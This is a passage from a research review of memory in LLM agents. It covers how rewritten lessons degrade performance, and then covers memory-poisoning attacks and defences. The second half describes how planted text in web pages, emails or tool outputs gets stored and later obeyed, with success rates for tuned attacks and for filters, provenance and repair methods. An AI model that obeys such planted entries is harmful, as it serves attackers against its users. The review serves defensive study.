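| Coarse, track record | 32.0% (1,818) | 34.0% (1,019) | 53.1% (1,115) |
| Coarse, both | 29.5% (377) | 35.6% (372) | 53.8% (160) |

With the strict filter, the frequency rule shrank the stores by 60% to 83% and changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points. A small change is expected, since the search rarely returned the deleted entries. The track-record rule deleted far fewer entries but raised accuracy by about four points for two of the agents. When the coarse judge supplied the scores, the same rule lowered the CIC-IoT Agent's accuracy by 7.6 points. An unreliable judge here both lets bad entries in and causes good ones to be deleted.

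The entries that the track-record rule removed had matched new tasks about as closely as the others, but the agent's outputs had not resembled the outputs stored in them. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay. In the version of their paper published in 2026, they add that some attempts that look correct can still mislead an agent that reuses them, and that later results can serve as "free quality labels" for stored entries. The labels take no extra work only if the agent finds out how its later tasks turned out. They are also noisy. EHRAgent reads four entries at a time, so a good entry's score drops when another entry causes a failure, and an entry about a hard kind of task may score badly even if it helps.

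The researchers also capped EHRAgent's store at its original size of 100 entries, replacing the least useful entries as better ones arrived. The agent still did better than it had with the original 100 entries.

### Correct solutions, worse answers

An agent can also spoil correct records by rewriting them, so keeping out every failed attempt wouldn't end the problem. Many memory systems perform consolidation after every task, rewriting several entries into a summary or general lesson. The lessons are meant to apply more widely than the original records.

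Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, using puzzles modelled on ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. The solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and writes a program that applies it. Each rule picks out certain objects, such as the largest or those inside a frame, and changes them, for example by recolouring them.

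In one experiment, GPT-5.4 was given 19 puzzles it had already solved without any memory. It went through them one at a time, with a correct solution to each, and updated its written lessons after every puzzle. After ten passes, it solved only 10 of the 19 (52.6%) with those lessons in its context. When it instead updated the lessons once per pass, using the whole set, it still solved at least 18.

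Over ten repetitions, GPT-5.4 solved an average of 55.8% of the puzzles with one-at-a-time updates and 70.0% with a single update. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share it failed, but the figures and tables show that it solved roughly that share.) Even the better method averaged only 70%, so the original 100% was probably partly luck. The researchers had chosen the puzzles because GPT-5.4 had solved them, and a model that solves a puzzle once may fail the next time. The 14-point gap between the two methods is therefore better evidence of damage than the fall from 100%.

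A wider set of 33 puzzles has a fairer baseline. GPT-5.4 had solved each one in at least five of ten runs without memory.

| Memory | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Lessons after one pass | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Lessons after ten passes | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The average hardly changed after one pass, but a third of the puzzles went unsolved in all ten runs. Chance can't explain this, because a puzzle with even odds of being solved would go unsolved in all ten runs only about once in a thousand times. To keep the average nearly the same, GPT-5.4 must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The lessons evidently made some puzzles easier and others almost impossible. By the tenth pass, its success rate on the puzzles it could still solve had also dropped, to about 64%.

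Prompt length doesn't account for the loss. When Zhang and colleagues padded the context from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000 with unrelated puzzles, GPT-5.4's score fell by 3.6 points and GPT-5.5's by 2.2.

Stronger models had the same problem. The researchers gave four models full control of their memory within OpenCode, a program for running coding agents. Each could inspect, revise and delete its notes, and had the largest available reasoning budget. The table gives their accuracy on 50 puzzles.

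| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models peaked between steps 32 and 128 and then declined. The peak is the best of several measurements, so some decline from it is likely by chance, and comparing the first and last columns is safer. By that comparison, Claude Sonnet 5 still gained eight points from its memory, GLM 5.2 gained nothing, and the other two each lost ten points, or five puzzles. Seven published memory methods, including Mem0, Letta and LangMem, also fell from their peaks in at least one setting.

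### How a lesson goes wrong

One cause is that the model combines tasks that don't belong together. In one run, GPT-5.4 went through 19 puzzles of six kinds ten times and ended up with a single lesson: treat the largest object as a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out whatever is inside. The next puzzle only required erasing every object of one colour. GPT-5.4 solved all ten test grids without memory, but with the lesson in its context, it wrote a program that looked for a frame and solved none. When it was free to store raw records, it eventually kept examples of all six kinds, which shows that it can tell them apart, but this took 568 examples. When it had to write a lesson after every eight examples, it often merged different kinds.

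Lessons also lose the conditions under which they apply. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, GPT-5.4 wrote ten general lessons, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano then updated them 200 times with new task records. After 20 updates, the store still held specific advice, such as that an agent can cool something at the fridge without putting it inside. After 200 updates, that advice was gone, and 21 of the 38 entries said to light the target with the desk lamp at all times, although this is relevant to only 8 of the 48 test tasks. Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 tasks with the original lessons, 22 with the final ones, and 19 with no memory.

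A single update can cause much of this damage. In a similar run, GPT-5 nano merged 50 entries into one, and Qwen3.5-27B's score dropped from 37 to 24. Anthropic's dreaming process leaves the old store unchanged, so it would at least let a developer restore the earlier memory.

When the tasks are too alike, the model makes the opposite mistake and writes lessons that fit only the cases it has seen. One ALFWorld lesson was to put a heated mug straight into the cabinet, which doesn't help if the task involves a countertop. Zhang and colleagues also gave an agent the same kind of puzzle repeatedly. It still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

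Failed attempts can also produce bad lessons. In another run, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 its failures as well as its successes, expecting it to remove bad lessons, but it turned a recurring bug into new bad lessons. Two of its five final lessons described a rule for shifting the strokes of "glyph-like objects", though no puzzle had such a rule. Errors can therefore spread through summaries as well as through the copied attempts that Xiong and colleagues studied.

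An agent can derive harmful advice even from perfect records. GPT-5.4 mini wrote eight procedures from 128 flawless sessions in WebShop, a simulated online shop. One procedure was to keep turning to the next page of results until a suitable product appeared, with no definition of "suitable" and no limit on the number of pages. Deleting only that procedure raised the model's fully correct purchases from 7 to 14 out of 50 and cut its page turns from 421 to 181. This was a single run, but the drop in page turns is consistent with removing an instruction to keep turning pages.

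Rewriting also makes track records unreliable. In ExpeL, a method in which the model votes for useful lessons, the top lesson began as advice on examining one object with another. After many edits, it had become a general recommendation to choose actions that advance the current goal. It had 99 votes, most of them cast for earlier versions. A deletion rule like the one Xiong and colleagues tested would have the same problem if an agent kept rewriting its entries.

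### Which part of the update does the damage?

Zhang and colleagues also limited how GPT-5.4 could update its lessons after each of 400 puzzles. Without memory, the model averaged 38.6% on the test puzzles.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| See and rewrite earlier lessons | 43.2% |
| See earlier lessons, but only add new ones | 50.0% |
| See earlier lessons, and add or delete but not rewrite | 64.0% |
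| Only add, without seeing earlier lessons | 70.0% |
| Keep the correct solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

The researchers call rewriting the most damaging step, but the table doesn't clearly support this. Forbidding it gained only 6.8 points, about as much as the first figure typically varied between runs. Hiding the earlier lessons gained another 20 points, which suggests that the model's old mistakes were influencing its new lessons. Hiding them didn't help when the model updated after every eight puzzles, perhaps because it then had fewer chances to build on a mistake. Even the best set of lessons did worse than the original solutions, so the model must lose something useful the first time it summarises them.

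Fewer, larger updates reduce the damage. When GPT-5.4 consolidated 32 puzzles at a time, its final accuracy was 59.0%, compared with 43.2% when it consolidated them one at a time. A larger batch contains more examples of each kind, which makes it easier to see which ones belong together.

### Keeping the original records

Zhang and colleagues compared task records with three methods that turn them into lessons: ACE, Agent Workflow Memory and Dynamic Cheatsheet. The table gives average success rates on ALFWorld over four repetitions. The 76.6% in the last row raises doubts about whether lessons are worth writing at all.

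| What the agent reads | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 51.6% | 50.5% |
| All task records | 91.1% | 81.9% |
| 64 task records | 89.0% | 79.8% |
| 16 task records | 76.8% | 69.1% |
| Lessons from ACE | 75.3% | 60.4% |
| Lessons from Agent Workflow Memory | 69.1% | 46.4% |
| Lessons from Dynamic Cheatsheet | 57.1% | 48.2% |

Just 16 records did at least as well as the best set of lessons. Results were closer on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. With Claude Haiku 4.5, ACE reached 74% and the best selection of records reached 70%, but in most comparisons at least one set of records did better.

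In the ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld tests, these records were not entirely raw, because a model had already condensed each task into a summary, sometimes with guidelines attached. But each record described a single task, and no later update merged it with others or changed it. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, the agent kept the actual solutions, and these also did best.

When GPT-5.4 could keep, delete or consolidate entries, it soon filled its space for raw records and wrote few lessons. The records alone gave nearly all of the improvement, and the lessons alone gave none. It is less certain that leaving the choice to the model helps. Over ten runs, free choice scored 49.0% against 43.2% for forced consolidation when the model updated its memory after every puzzle, but 39.8% against 47.8% when it updated after every eight.

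### The case for consolidation

In all of these comparisons, the agent read its whole memory at once instead of searching it. A few hundred short records fit into a context window, but the records of a year's work may not, and an agent that has to search its records faces retrieval interference. Long task logs also take up more of the context than short lessons do, so fewer of them fit.

Zhang and colleagues accept this, calling raw records the safer default for today's models but not a long-term answer, because histories grow without limit and are hard to recombine for new kinds of task. A hundred logs of fixing failed tests may all show that the agent should first check which tests ran. One sentence stating this could replace them and also help on a project unlike any in the logs.

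Consolidation helps at first. All four models in the OpenCode test improved before they declined, and GLM 5.2's score initially doubled. *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2026) reports gains from a more selective system, which analyses why attempts failed, adds only validated lessons and removes outdated ones. With this memory, Qwen3-8B outperformed the larger Qwen3-14B, which had none. The comparison shows that selected lessons can be better than no memory, but not that they are better than the records they came from.

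An agent can keep both its records and the lessons it writes from them. Zhang and colleagues draw on complementary learning systems, a theory of human memory in which the brain records single events quickly in one system and builds general knowledge slowly in another, so that new learning doesn't overwrite old. An agent could likewise keep its records in one store and write lessons to a second, in large batches sorted by kind of task. If each lesson listed the records it came from, the agent could check a doubtful lesson against them or rewrite it.

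## How do planted entries steer an agent, and does a larger store dilute them?

In memory poisoning, an attacker plants an entry in an agent's memory and relies on the agent's tendency to follow its stored records. The entry can keep influencing the agent for months, whereas an ordinary prompt injection, which hides instructions in text the model is reading, usually stops having an effect when the session ends.

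Suppose Dana's assistant reads a restaurant's web page while planning a dinner, and the page leads it to record that Dana prefers that restaurant. The restaurant gains nothing unless the assistant writes the false preference to its store, a later search returns it, and the reader acts on it. The chance of success is therefore

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(acted on | retrieved)

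If each factor is 0.8, the attack works about half the time. The size of the store mainly affects the second factor. It can also affect the third, because the search may return genuine entries that contradict the planted one.

### Who can plant an entry?

Some attackers can edit the store itself, for instance through a misconfigured database. Others can only talk to the agent, which is dangerous when several people share a store, as when a company's assistant answers one employee with something it learned from another. The weakest attackers control only a web page, an email or a tool's output, and wait for the agent to read it. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this indirect memory poisoning in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*.

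Early attacks needed access to the store. PoisonedRAG added five texts per target question to collections of about a million documents and succeeded about 90% of the time, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). AgentPoison (2024) put entries directly into agents' stores, and Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, reports that one planted entry among 23,000 was enough for a 62% success rate. MINJA (2025) doesn't need access to the store. Its attacker sends the agent ordinary-looking queries and relies on the agent to save the harmful records itself. MINJA reported that the agent did so more than 95% of the time and that the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on most datasets, according to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026).

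Commercial products are vulnerable too. Dash and colleagues cite incidents involving Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers published *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, about what they call AI recommendation poisoning. The title suggests a motive much like the restaurant's. The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP) includes planted content under "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses" in its 2025 list of common weaknesses in language-model applications. Experiments that measure how often attacks succeed can't show how often people attempt them.

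### How often do agents store planted text and act on it?

Dash and colleagues measured both steps with MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attacks released in June 2026. Each attack hides text in something the agent reads during a task. The researchers then inspected the store, opened a new session with a related request and checked whether the response followed the planted entry. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on GPT-OSS-120B. Each cell of the table gives the share of attacks that the agent wrote to its store, followed by the share of those stored entries that influenced the later session.

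| What the planted text contains | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| A command to save something | 18% / 44% | 43% / 86% |
| A command that waits for a reply from the user | 68% / 14% | 76% / 93% |
| A repeated claim that ends up in a summary | 45% / 11% | 85% / 70% |
| A plausible false fact | 8% / 6% | 65% / 42% |
| A false record of a past success | 32% / 12% | 73% / 35% |
| A harmful step in a reusable procedure | not applicable | 58% / 62% |

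The paper's average success rate of 50.46% measures only how often attacks succeed in writing the entry. The chance that an attack changes the later session is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes, calculated by multiplying the two numbers in each cell and averaging over the types of attack.

Hermes saves information more readily than OpenClaw. It also puts its stored memories into the model's instructions at the start of every session, so a planted entry reaches the model without a search. In OpenClaw, an entry reaches the model only if the agent calls its search tool and the search returns that entry. The features that make Hermes better at remembering also make it easier to poison. These rates come from a single model, and in some tests the researchers labelled the planted text as untrusted external data, so rates in real use could differ.

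Rates were much higher in a test of office assistants that read email and calendar invitations. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) ran 16 attacks five times on each combination of five memory designs and four models. The agents stored about 98% of the planted messages and acted on about 60%. Only the two designs that rewrite a message before saving it, Mem0 and ExpeL, ever lost the planted content. Agents using ExpeL were also the least likely to act on it, with rates from 28% to 63% depending on the model. Torres and colleagues attribute this to ExpeL treating entries as examples of past attempts rather than facts. Each store held only one simulated working week, so a planted entry competed with few genuine ones.

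*MemPoison* (2026) found corruption rates between 55% and 67% across ten agents with no defence. Text that arrived through tools or other agents did more damage than text from the user. Without poisoning, each agent answered at least 91% of questions correctly, so an agent's ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to its resistance to poisoning.

### What happens over many sessions

These tests mostly check a single later request. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed planted entries through long sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The planted text appears once, in a tool's output during the first task, and the agent then works through the remaining tasks without further interference. The researchers tested five memory systems on 93 sequences of 3 to 35 tasks, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the main model. The table shows the results before and after they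 tuned the planted text to each system.

| Memory system | Entry stored | Retrieved on later tasks | Later tasks steered | Sequences steered at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% → 98% | 90% → 93% | 21% → 44% | 46% → 71% |
| Graphiti | 98% → 100% | 33% → 31% | 8% → 9% | 25% → 30% |
| Letta | 99% → 96% | 65% → 72% | 15% → 46% | 17% → 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% → 77% | 57% → 72% | 8% → 21% | 15% → 40% |
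| Memora | 98% → 99% | 86% → 93% | 20% → 30% | 39% → 67% |

Four of the five systems stored nearly every planted entry, so the differences between those four arose after storage. Graphiti kept the harmful text but searched only the short facts it had extracted, which often omitted the instruction. Tuning helped the attacker mainly by making the agent more likely to obey an entry once the search returned it. With A-MEM, for example, tuning hardly changed the share of later tasks on which the search returned the entry, but the agent obeyed returned entries about twice as often.

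An agent can retrieve a planted entry without following it. When GPT-5.4 mini replaced Luna, Graphiti returned the tuned entry on 38% of later tasks, but the agent followed it on only 0.3%.

Planted entries also multiplied. An agent that follows a planted instruction may record what it did, and that record keeps a copy of the instruction. In A-MEM, 63% of the later tasks that retrieved tuned planted content retrieved at least one such copy. Deleting only the original entry would leave these copies in the store. Agents spread their own mistakes through the same loop.

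### Does growth protect the agent?

The restaurant's entry competes only with other entries that match a request for a dinner booking, so adding a thousand notes about train times should not change its rank. By this argument, a growing store protects an agent only if some of the new entries match the queries the attacker is targeting.

Adding texts that contain the right answers does help a great deal. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding a medium and then a large amount of such texts to document collections. The table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions for one version of PoisonedRAG and for the attack that held up best, with GPT-4o mini reading the top five texts.

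| Collection | PoisonedRAG | Most resistant attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 88% |
| Medium expansion | 11% | 50% |
| Large expansion | 3% | 20% |

In the original collection, the top five usually included only one correct text, which left four places for planted ones. The texts added to expand the collection took those places and also affected the reader's choice. When the researchers increased k on the expanded collections, the search returned more planted texts, but most attacks didn't become more successful, because it also returned more correct texts.

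An agent's store rarely offers this protection, since it may hold only one entry about a given fact. Storing extra copies isn't a safe fix, because they can crowd out both planted entries and true updates.

Sunil and colleagues tested how genuine entries affect an attack on an agent that answers questions about health records. The attacker tries to make the agent return one patient's data when a clinician asks about another. The store started either empty or with six genuine entries, two of them about the targeted patient. When the agent retrieved three entries per question, the genuine entries cut the attack's success rate from 62% to 6.67% with GPT-4o mini and from 52.94% to 0% with Llama 3.1 8B.

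The attack worked again when the agent retrieved more entries. At k = 10, with four planted queries instead of two, it succeeded 38% of the time with GPT-4o mini and 27% with Llama. For GPT-4o mini, those ten entries were probably the entire store, six genuine and four planted, so the search would have excluded nothing. The success rate was still well below 62%, which suggests that the genuine entries also influenced the reader.

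The authors expect attacks to be much harder in hospital systems with millions of records. The experiment is too small to support this, because it used one pair of patients and at most six genuine entries. It also never varied the unrelated entries separately from the two about the targeted patient. If those two provided most of the protection, a million records about other patients might add little.

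MemoryDojo tests what happens when a store grows mostly with entries unrelated to the tasks. Before the tasks began, the researchers filled each store with about 48 sessions of harmless everyday chat, or roughly 500 messages. The table compares results without and with this history, on sequences that mix all four kinds of task.

| Memory system | Planted entry retrieved | Later tasks steered | Sequences steered at least once |
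|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70% → 38% | 8.2% → 4.7% | 47% → 31% |
| Graphiti | 13% → 5% | 2.7% → 1.5% | 25% → 13% |
| Letta | 56% → 8% | 14.3% → 0% | 38% → 0% |
| Mem0 | 38% → 19% | 6.4% → 2.6% | 32% → 22% |
| Memora | 74% → 44% | 8.4% → 5.3% | 60% → 45% |

So growth elsewhere diluted the planted entries in all five systems. In A-MEM and Memora, almost all of the loss came from the search retrieving the entry less often. Once the agent had retrieved it, the agent followed it about as often as before. The cause is probably different in Letta, which keeps a block of text permanently in the model's context. Yang and colleagues suggest that an established history influences what gets into that block.

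The argument about train times probably fails here because the planted text had to be retrieved for many different tasks. An entry about one kind of task only loosely matches a request from another area, so almost any chat message could outrank it. Ding and colleagues likewise found that unrelated entries lowered recall under dense retrieval.

The protection is also weaker than it looks in the middle column. With Memora, the planted entry steered only about one task in twenty after the history was in place, but the sequences average 22 tasks, and 45% of the sequences went wrong at least once. An assistant that handles dozens of requests a week gives a planted entry many chances to steer one of them.

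A planted entry aimed at a narrower subject is harder to dilute. Zang and colleagues tested an attack of this kind with stores of 100 to 3,000 genuine entries, including the ones that answer the test questions. In the worst case for the attacker, a larger store cut the planted entry's retrieval rate from 99% to 77%, and the attack still worked 59% to 69% of the time. If every query were alike, a 77% retrieval rate when the agent retrieves five entries per query (k = 5) would mean only about three of the 3,000 genuine entries outranked the planted one.

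Waiting for the store to grow is a poor defence against a well-targeted planted entry. A larger store could eventually keep that entry from being retrieved, but it would probably do the same to many genuine entries first. An attacker can word an entry to match the expected queries, while an assistant noting a fact in passing doesn't know what anyone will ask.

### Using genuine entries as a defence

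Sharma found a way to make genuine entries count even when the planted one ranks first. The agent retrieves up to m candidates, draws five of them at random and answers from those. It does this five times and takes the majority verdict. A single planted entry appears in any one draw with probability 5/m, and the attacker needs it in at least three of the five. If the reader obeys the entry every time it appears, the chance of success is

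Σ C(5, i) × (5/m)ⁱ × (1 − 5/m)⁵⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 3, 4 and 5

This gives 41.5% for m = 11 and 10.4% for m = 20. Sharma tested the method on questions about an invented company's policies, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the reader. Without the defence, one planted entry succeeded in 14 of 15 scenarios. With the defence, the success rate fell to 37.8% when the store held ten genuine entries and 8.0% when it held twenty.

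This dilution comes from the random draw, so it stops once the store has enough entries to fill all m places. Even a store of a million entries supplies only 20 candidates, and most of them need to be genuine. If three of the 20 are planted, the limit rises to 68.4%.

The defence lowered accuracy on harmless questions from 90% to 85%, and it requires five answers to each question. The vote relies on a judge model that labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither. An agent that could reliably label answers this way in real use would have little need for the vote, so a practical version would have to group answers by meaning instead.

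Developers can also work on the last step by giving stored entries less authority. In *Membrane* (2026), a guard model consults stored lessons about which requests are safe, but treats them as background rather than as rules. When attackers poisoned 20% of the new lessons, the success rate of harmful requests rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%, although refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. The search returned poisoned lessons at most 7.5% of the time, and a second check removed at least a third of those. Even when attackers wrote directly into the store, their success rate never exceeded 2.5%. This approach suits a guard that can judge a request without its memory, but Dana's assistant has no other way of knowing where Dana works.

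### Can a filter recognise planted text?

A filter can inspect text before the agent stores it. Dash and colleagues tried four prompt injection detectors. The table separates attacks with visible signs, such as commands or conspicuous repetition, from attacks that look like ordinary content.

| Detector | Caught, visible signs | Caught, ordinary-looking | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
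| PIGuard | 52% | 18% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 29% | 11% | 53% |
| CommandSans | 68% | 28% | 45% |
| PromptArmor | 84% | 43% | 1% |

DataFilter and CommandSans block about half of harmless texts, which would make an agent nearly useless. PromptArmor wrongly flags only 1%, but if one text in a thousand is an attack, then out of 100,000 texts it would flag about 1,000 harmless ones and catch about 68 of the 100 attacks. Adapting three of the detectors to memory poisoning didn't solve the problem. PIGuard's overall detection rate rose from 38% to 48%, while PromptArmor's fell from 68% to 62%.

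Torres and colleagues built a filter specifically for memory. In its strictest form, a language model scores each candidate entry on seven criteria, including whether the entry could redirect the agent's behaviour and how far to trust its source. A second model then looks for signs that the text has manipulated the first. This version let in about 15% of the planted messages on average with GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 77% with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

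They also added a check on each entry at retrieval. Together, the two checks cut the attack's overall success to below 12% with the three stronger models and to about 20% with Llama. In the one memory design they report in detail, the score for how closely answers matched the reference fell by at most 0.04 with most models, and the agent chose the right tool about as often as before. But the attackers in this test didn't know about the filter, and the paper leaves attackers who adapt to it for future work. A filter that considers only how useful an entry might be let in 84% of planted messages on average.

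*MemPoison* tested a defence that cleans entries and found that it left an overall corruption rate of 27%, ranging from 8% at the easiest level of attack to 37% at the hardest.

Filters that rely on a model's confidence can reject harmless entries or accept planted ones. Sunil and colleagues had a model give each candidate entry a trust score and stored only the entries with high scores. With GPT-4o mini, the filter rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, which left the agent with no memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries, 54 of them planted, and gave them all the maximum score, so a later check against the same score couldn't remove any.

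Defences that compare retrieved texts with one another or with the model's own knowledge have a different drawback. In the retrieval benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, a system called TrustRAG cut PoisonedRAG's success from 62% to 5%. But it lowered accuracy from 99% to 82% on questions where another attack had failed anyway. Sharma tested a simpler check that compares the model's answers with and without memory and discards the memory if they differ. It reduced the attack's success to 3.8%, slightly lower than random sampling did. But the model had no independent knowledge of the company's policies, so the check would presumably discard true entries about them too.

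Sharma argues that no fixed filter based only on an entry's content and the query can guarantee protection, because an attacker can insert one false claim into a fluent text that still looks relevant. The proof is loose, and a filter that rejects everything is an obvious exception. But the problem is real for an assistant that must accept updates it can't verify, since a false update can read exactly like a true one. Sharma's other defence therefore checks a cryptographic signature, rather than the wording, to establish whether the entry came through the agent's normal writing process.

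## What does recording the source of each entry achieve?

A signature can show that an entry came through the agent's normal writing process, but not what the agent was reading when it wrote the entry. Provenance is a fuller record of an entry's origin: who or what supplied the information, when and in which session, how far to trust it, and which earlier entries, called parents, the agent used to write the new one.

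A developer can use the recorded source of each entry to help the model reading the entries weigh them, and a label in the text may be enough for this. The developer can also use the source to stop doubtful entries from authorising risky actions, but this requires storing it in a field that the model can't edit. Removing everything that the agent derived from a bad entry requires links between entries.

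### How trust passes into a summary

Suppose a web page tells an agent to resume a certain workflow whenever it sets up a monitor. When the agent later condenses its notes, it records the instruction as the user's preference. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, call this laundering, because the agent keeps the instruction but loses the record that it came from someone other than the user.

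One remedy stores each entry's text with its source, trust level, rewrite history and risk labels, plus a flag if the entry derives from outside material. The trust levels, from lowest to highest, are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, confirmed by the user, and system. The software around the model fills in every field except the text, using its own logs of where each input came from. If the model writes "the user has confirmed this" in an entry, the entry's trust level doesn't change.

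A claim q in a summary then gets no more trust than its least trusted source:

trust(q) ≤ min trust(sᵢ), over all sources sᵢ that support q

The level can rise only if the software records that the user approved that particular action and target.

A simpler version gives a summary the lowest trust level among the entries it was made from, so a summary of four facts from the user and one web page is trusted only as much as the web page. *AgentKernel* (2026) points out that labelling an entire session by its worst input would make most of an agent's memory unusable, and labels each entry separately instead. Xu and colleagues label each claim. If the software can't tell which source supports a claim, it uses the lowest trust level among the possible sources.

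### A hostile entry in a summary

Suppose Dana's assistant is organising a team dinner and has read a web page that a restaurant called Marlow's planted. The assistant merges five entries into a summary, then writes a plan and a reminder. The table uses the simpler rule for summaries.

| Entry | Source | Parents | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The team dinner is on 12 June, for eight people. | Calendar | None | Trusted tool |
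| 2. Dana can spend £400 on the dinner. | Dana | None | User history |
| 3. Dana can't eat peanuts. | Dana | None | User history |
| 4. Dana always books Marlow's and pays in advance. | Web page | None | External |
| 5. Dana likes quiet restaurants. | Dana | None | User history |
| 6. Dinner for eight on 12 June, £400, quiet, no peanuts. Book Marlow's and pay in advance. | Assistant | 1 to 5 | External |
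| 7. Pay the £200 deposit by Friday. | Assistant | 6 | External |
| 8. Keep the evening of 12 June free. | Assistant | 1, 6 | External |

If Dana notices that entry 4 is false, the assistant can follow the links forward to entries 6, 7 and 8 and set them aside. It can then rewrite the summary from the four other entries it was based on and plan again. The reminder can stay because the calendar supports it without the summary. If the assistant has already paid the deposit, it can use the links to identify the payment but not to reverse it.

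Without parent links, the assistant can delete entry 4, but the recommendation of Marlow's will remain in the summary, with nothing to distinguish it from Dana's real preferences. Searching for "Marlow's" would find the summary but miss the plan, which doesn't name the restaurant. Deleting everything written since the assistant read the page would remove all three entries, but also anything else it had learned since then.

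The assistant has to record the links between entries and their sources as it writes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, notes that an agent that summarises without keeping these links destroys the trail a later deletion would need to follow. Another survey, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), recommends quarantining a suspect entry and saving its links before deleting anything, so that the repair doesn't erase the evidence.

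### Removing everything derived from an entry

Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, gives a strict definition of this kind of deletion. The set of messages to remove with message m is

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′), for every m′ that the model wrote with m in its context

and a deletion is correct if it removes this whole set and nothing else. In one example, a user's first message says that they live in Paris, and the model uses it to write messages 2, 4 and 8. All four have to go, even though a search for "Paris" might not find the later ones.

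Ohrimenko compared this method with deletion by similarity, using invented personal facts and a small model, GPT-4.1 nano. With links, the system's accuracy was 2.5% on the facts it was asked to delete and stayed at 100% on the facts the user wanted to keep. When it instead deleted every message whose similarity to the request was above a fairly low threshold, it still answered 9% of questions about the deleted facts, and its accuracy on the others fell from 100% to 86%. Lowering the threshold until the system forgot as thoroughly as it had with links reduced that accuracy to 25.8%.

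This precision depends on what the model reads. Chatbots usually keep the latest exchange in context, so each reply derives from the one before it, and deleting the first message would delete the whole conversation. Ohrimenko's system therefore gives the model at most five stored messages, chosen by similarity. It was less accurate than a model that read everything on one set of long conversations (79% versus 84%), but more accurate on a set of facts about invented authors (89% versus 68%).

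The links also miss connections between the user's own messages. "I usually run next to the Seine" suggests Paris too, but the model didn't write it, so no link leads to it. Tracking only copied text would miss even more. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) argues that untrusted input can also spread through an agent's decisions. For example, a page could persuade Dana's assistant to rule out a rival restaurant without any of the page's words appearing in the plan.

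### Repairing an agent after a failure

Removing bad entries doesn't finish the repair if the agent has already acted on them. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested repairs on 150 failed tasks in shopping, travel and customer support, with GPT-4o as the model. Their method follows links from the faulty entry to later claims, plans and tool calls, keeps whatever has independent support, and redoes the steps that affect the answer. The table shows how many cases each repair fixed, and how many of those failed again when the researchers repeated the last request with the repaired store. The fourth column combines the two.

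| Repair | Fixed | Of those, failed again | Fixed and stayed fixed | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the entries the agent retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% | 4.1 |
| Erase the whole store | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 4.0 |
| Have a language model judge what to redo | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Follow links, redo only what affects the answer | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.7 |
| Follow links, redo almost everything | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.0 |

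The selective method fixed the most answers, but the language-model judge fixed more answers permanently. Redoing almost everything produced the most lasting repairs, but used about four times the resources of the selective method. With stale entries, 78.1% of the selective method's successful repairs later failed.

The method removed very few derived entries in the test. Of 143 candidates, 141 stayed because they had some other support, and the method quarantined none. Its rule is lenient, since one good source is enough to keep an entry even if that source supports only part of the content. Dana's summary would probably survive under that rule, because four good entries support most of it, and so would the advice to book Marlow's. The method also needs someone to identify the faulty entry first.

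Some of the same researchers use links to deal with facts that go out of date. In Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), *PACMI*, when news arrives that a hotel has sold out, the old entry about a vacancy is marked as superseded. The claim that this entry supported now needs checking, and the booking plan based on that claim is kept only as history. Truth maintenance systems, which date from the 1970s, similarly recorded the reasons for each belief and withdrew the belief when those reasons failed.

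PACMI answered 99% of 300 questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. The links explain little of this lead. Without a separate check for outdated assumptions in the question, PACMI's accuracy fell to 83%, below the alternative's 90%. When invalidity no longer spread along the links, its errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old entries and one new one, and the reader received five of the seven, so it nearly always saw the new fact anyway. The benchmark also supplied the links, and the correct states followed from them mechanically, so the result shows that PACMI can follow correct links but doesn't show that an agent can create them.

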